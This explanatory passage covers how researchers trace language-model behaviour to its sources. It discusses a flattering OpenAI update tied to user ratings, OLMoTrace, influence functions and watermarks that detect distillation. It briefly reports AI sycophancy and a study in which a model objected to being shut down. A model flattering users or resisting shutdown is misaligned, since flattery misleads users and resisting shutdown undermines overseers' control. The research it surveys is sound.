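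Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The trial was a weak check, because people who give a thumbs-up to flattery will probably also prefer a flattering model. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time, but the target was whether the answer served them well.

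Laboratory evidence that raters reward agreement makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison that removed only the user ratings, so this case doesn't show how much of the change in behaviour the ratings caused.

### Tracing behaviour to its source

Several methods try to identify the source of a model's behaviour directly. The simplest is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Olmo models, whose training data are public. Within seconds, it searches trillions of tokens for long passages that match an answer word for word and displays the documents that contain them. A user can see, for example, that a surprising claim appears on a particular web page. A match does not prove that the page caused the answer,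 since the model might have written the same words without it. The method also finds nothing when a model restates what it learned in new words.

*Influence functions* estimate causes instead of matching words. They predict how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence of example z on f ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here f is the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a certain answer, and L(z) is the model's loss on the example. The symbol ∇ denotes the direction in weight space in which a quantity rises fastest. The minus sign is there because giving the example more weight in training moves the model towards a lower loss on it. H describes how sharply the overall training loss curves, so H⁻¹ makes the predicted movement smaller in directions where changing the weights would quickly raise that loss. The influence is large if this movement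 also changes f substantially.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied an approximation of this formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They looked for the training texts that most influenced an answer in which a model objected to being shut down. For a small model, these were mostly texts that shared words with the answer, while for the largest model they were related in theme, such as a science-fiction scene about a computer that does not want to die. The calculation takes so much computation that the researchers could search only part of the training data. It also predicts the effect of a small change near the finished model, not the result of retraining without the text, and it may miss influences spread thinly over many examples, as in subliminal learning.

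A company that wants to know whether others train on its model's outputs can add a *watermark* to them in advance. In a common scheme, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, depending on the tokens just before, and the teacher slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice this preference, but a student trained on the text can learn it. Anyone with the key can then count favoured tokens in the student's output. If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are from the favoured half, that is 200 more than expected by chance, or four standard deviations. An excess at least that large would happen by chance about three times in 100,000.

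Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, detected a watermarked teacher with high confidence even when only 5 percent of a student's training text carried the watermark. However, *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) reports that a student's developer can remove the inherited watermark through targeted paraphrasing of the training text or a correction to the student's output. Detection also doesn't establish how the watermark reached the student, which could have picked it up from web pages where other people had published the teacher's text.

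Without a watermark, an investigator can compare a student's writing with that of several possible teachers. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained students for tasks such as summarising and answering questions, then tried to identify each student's teacher. Shared words and phrases were unreliable clues. Patterns in the order of parts of speech, such as two adjectives before a noun, worked better because students reproduced them from their teachers. But the method chooses from a fixed list of candidates, so the closest match may be the wrong model if the real teacher isn't on the list, or if the student learned from several teachers and from web text that includes their output.
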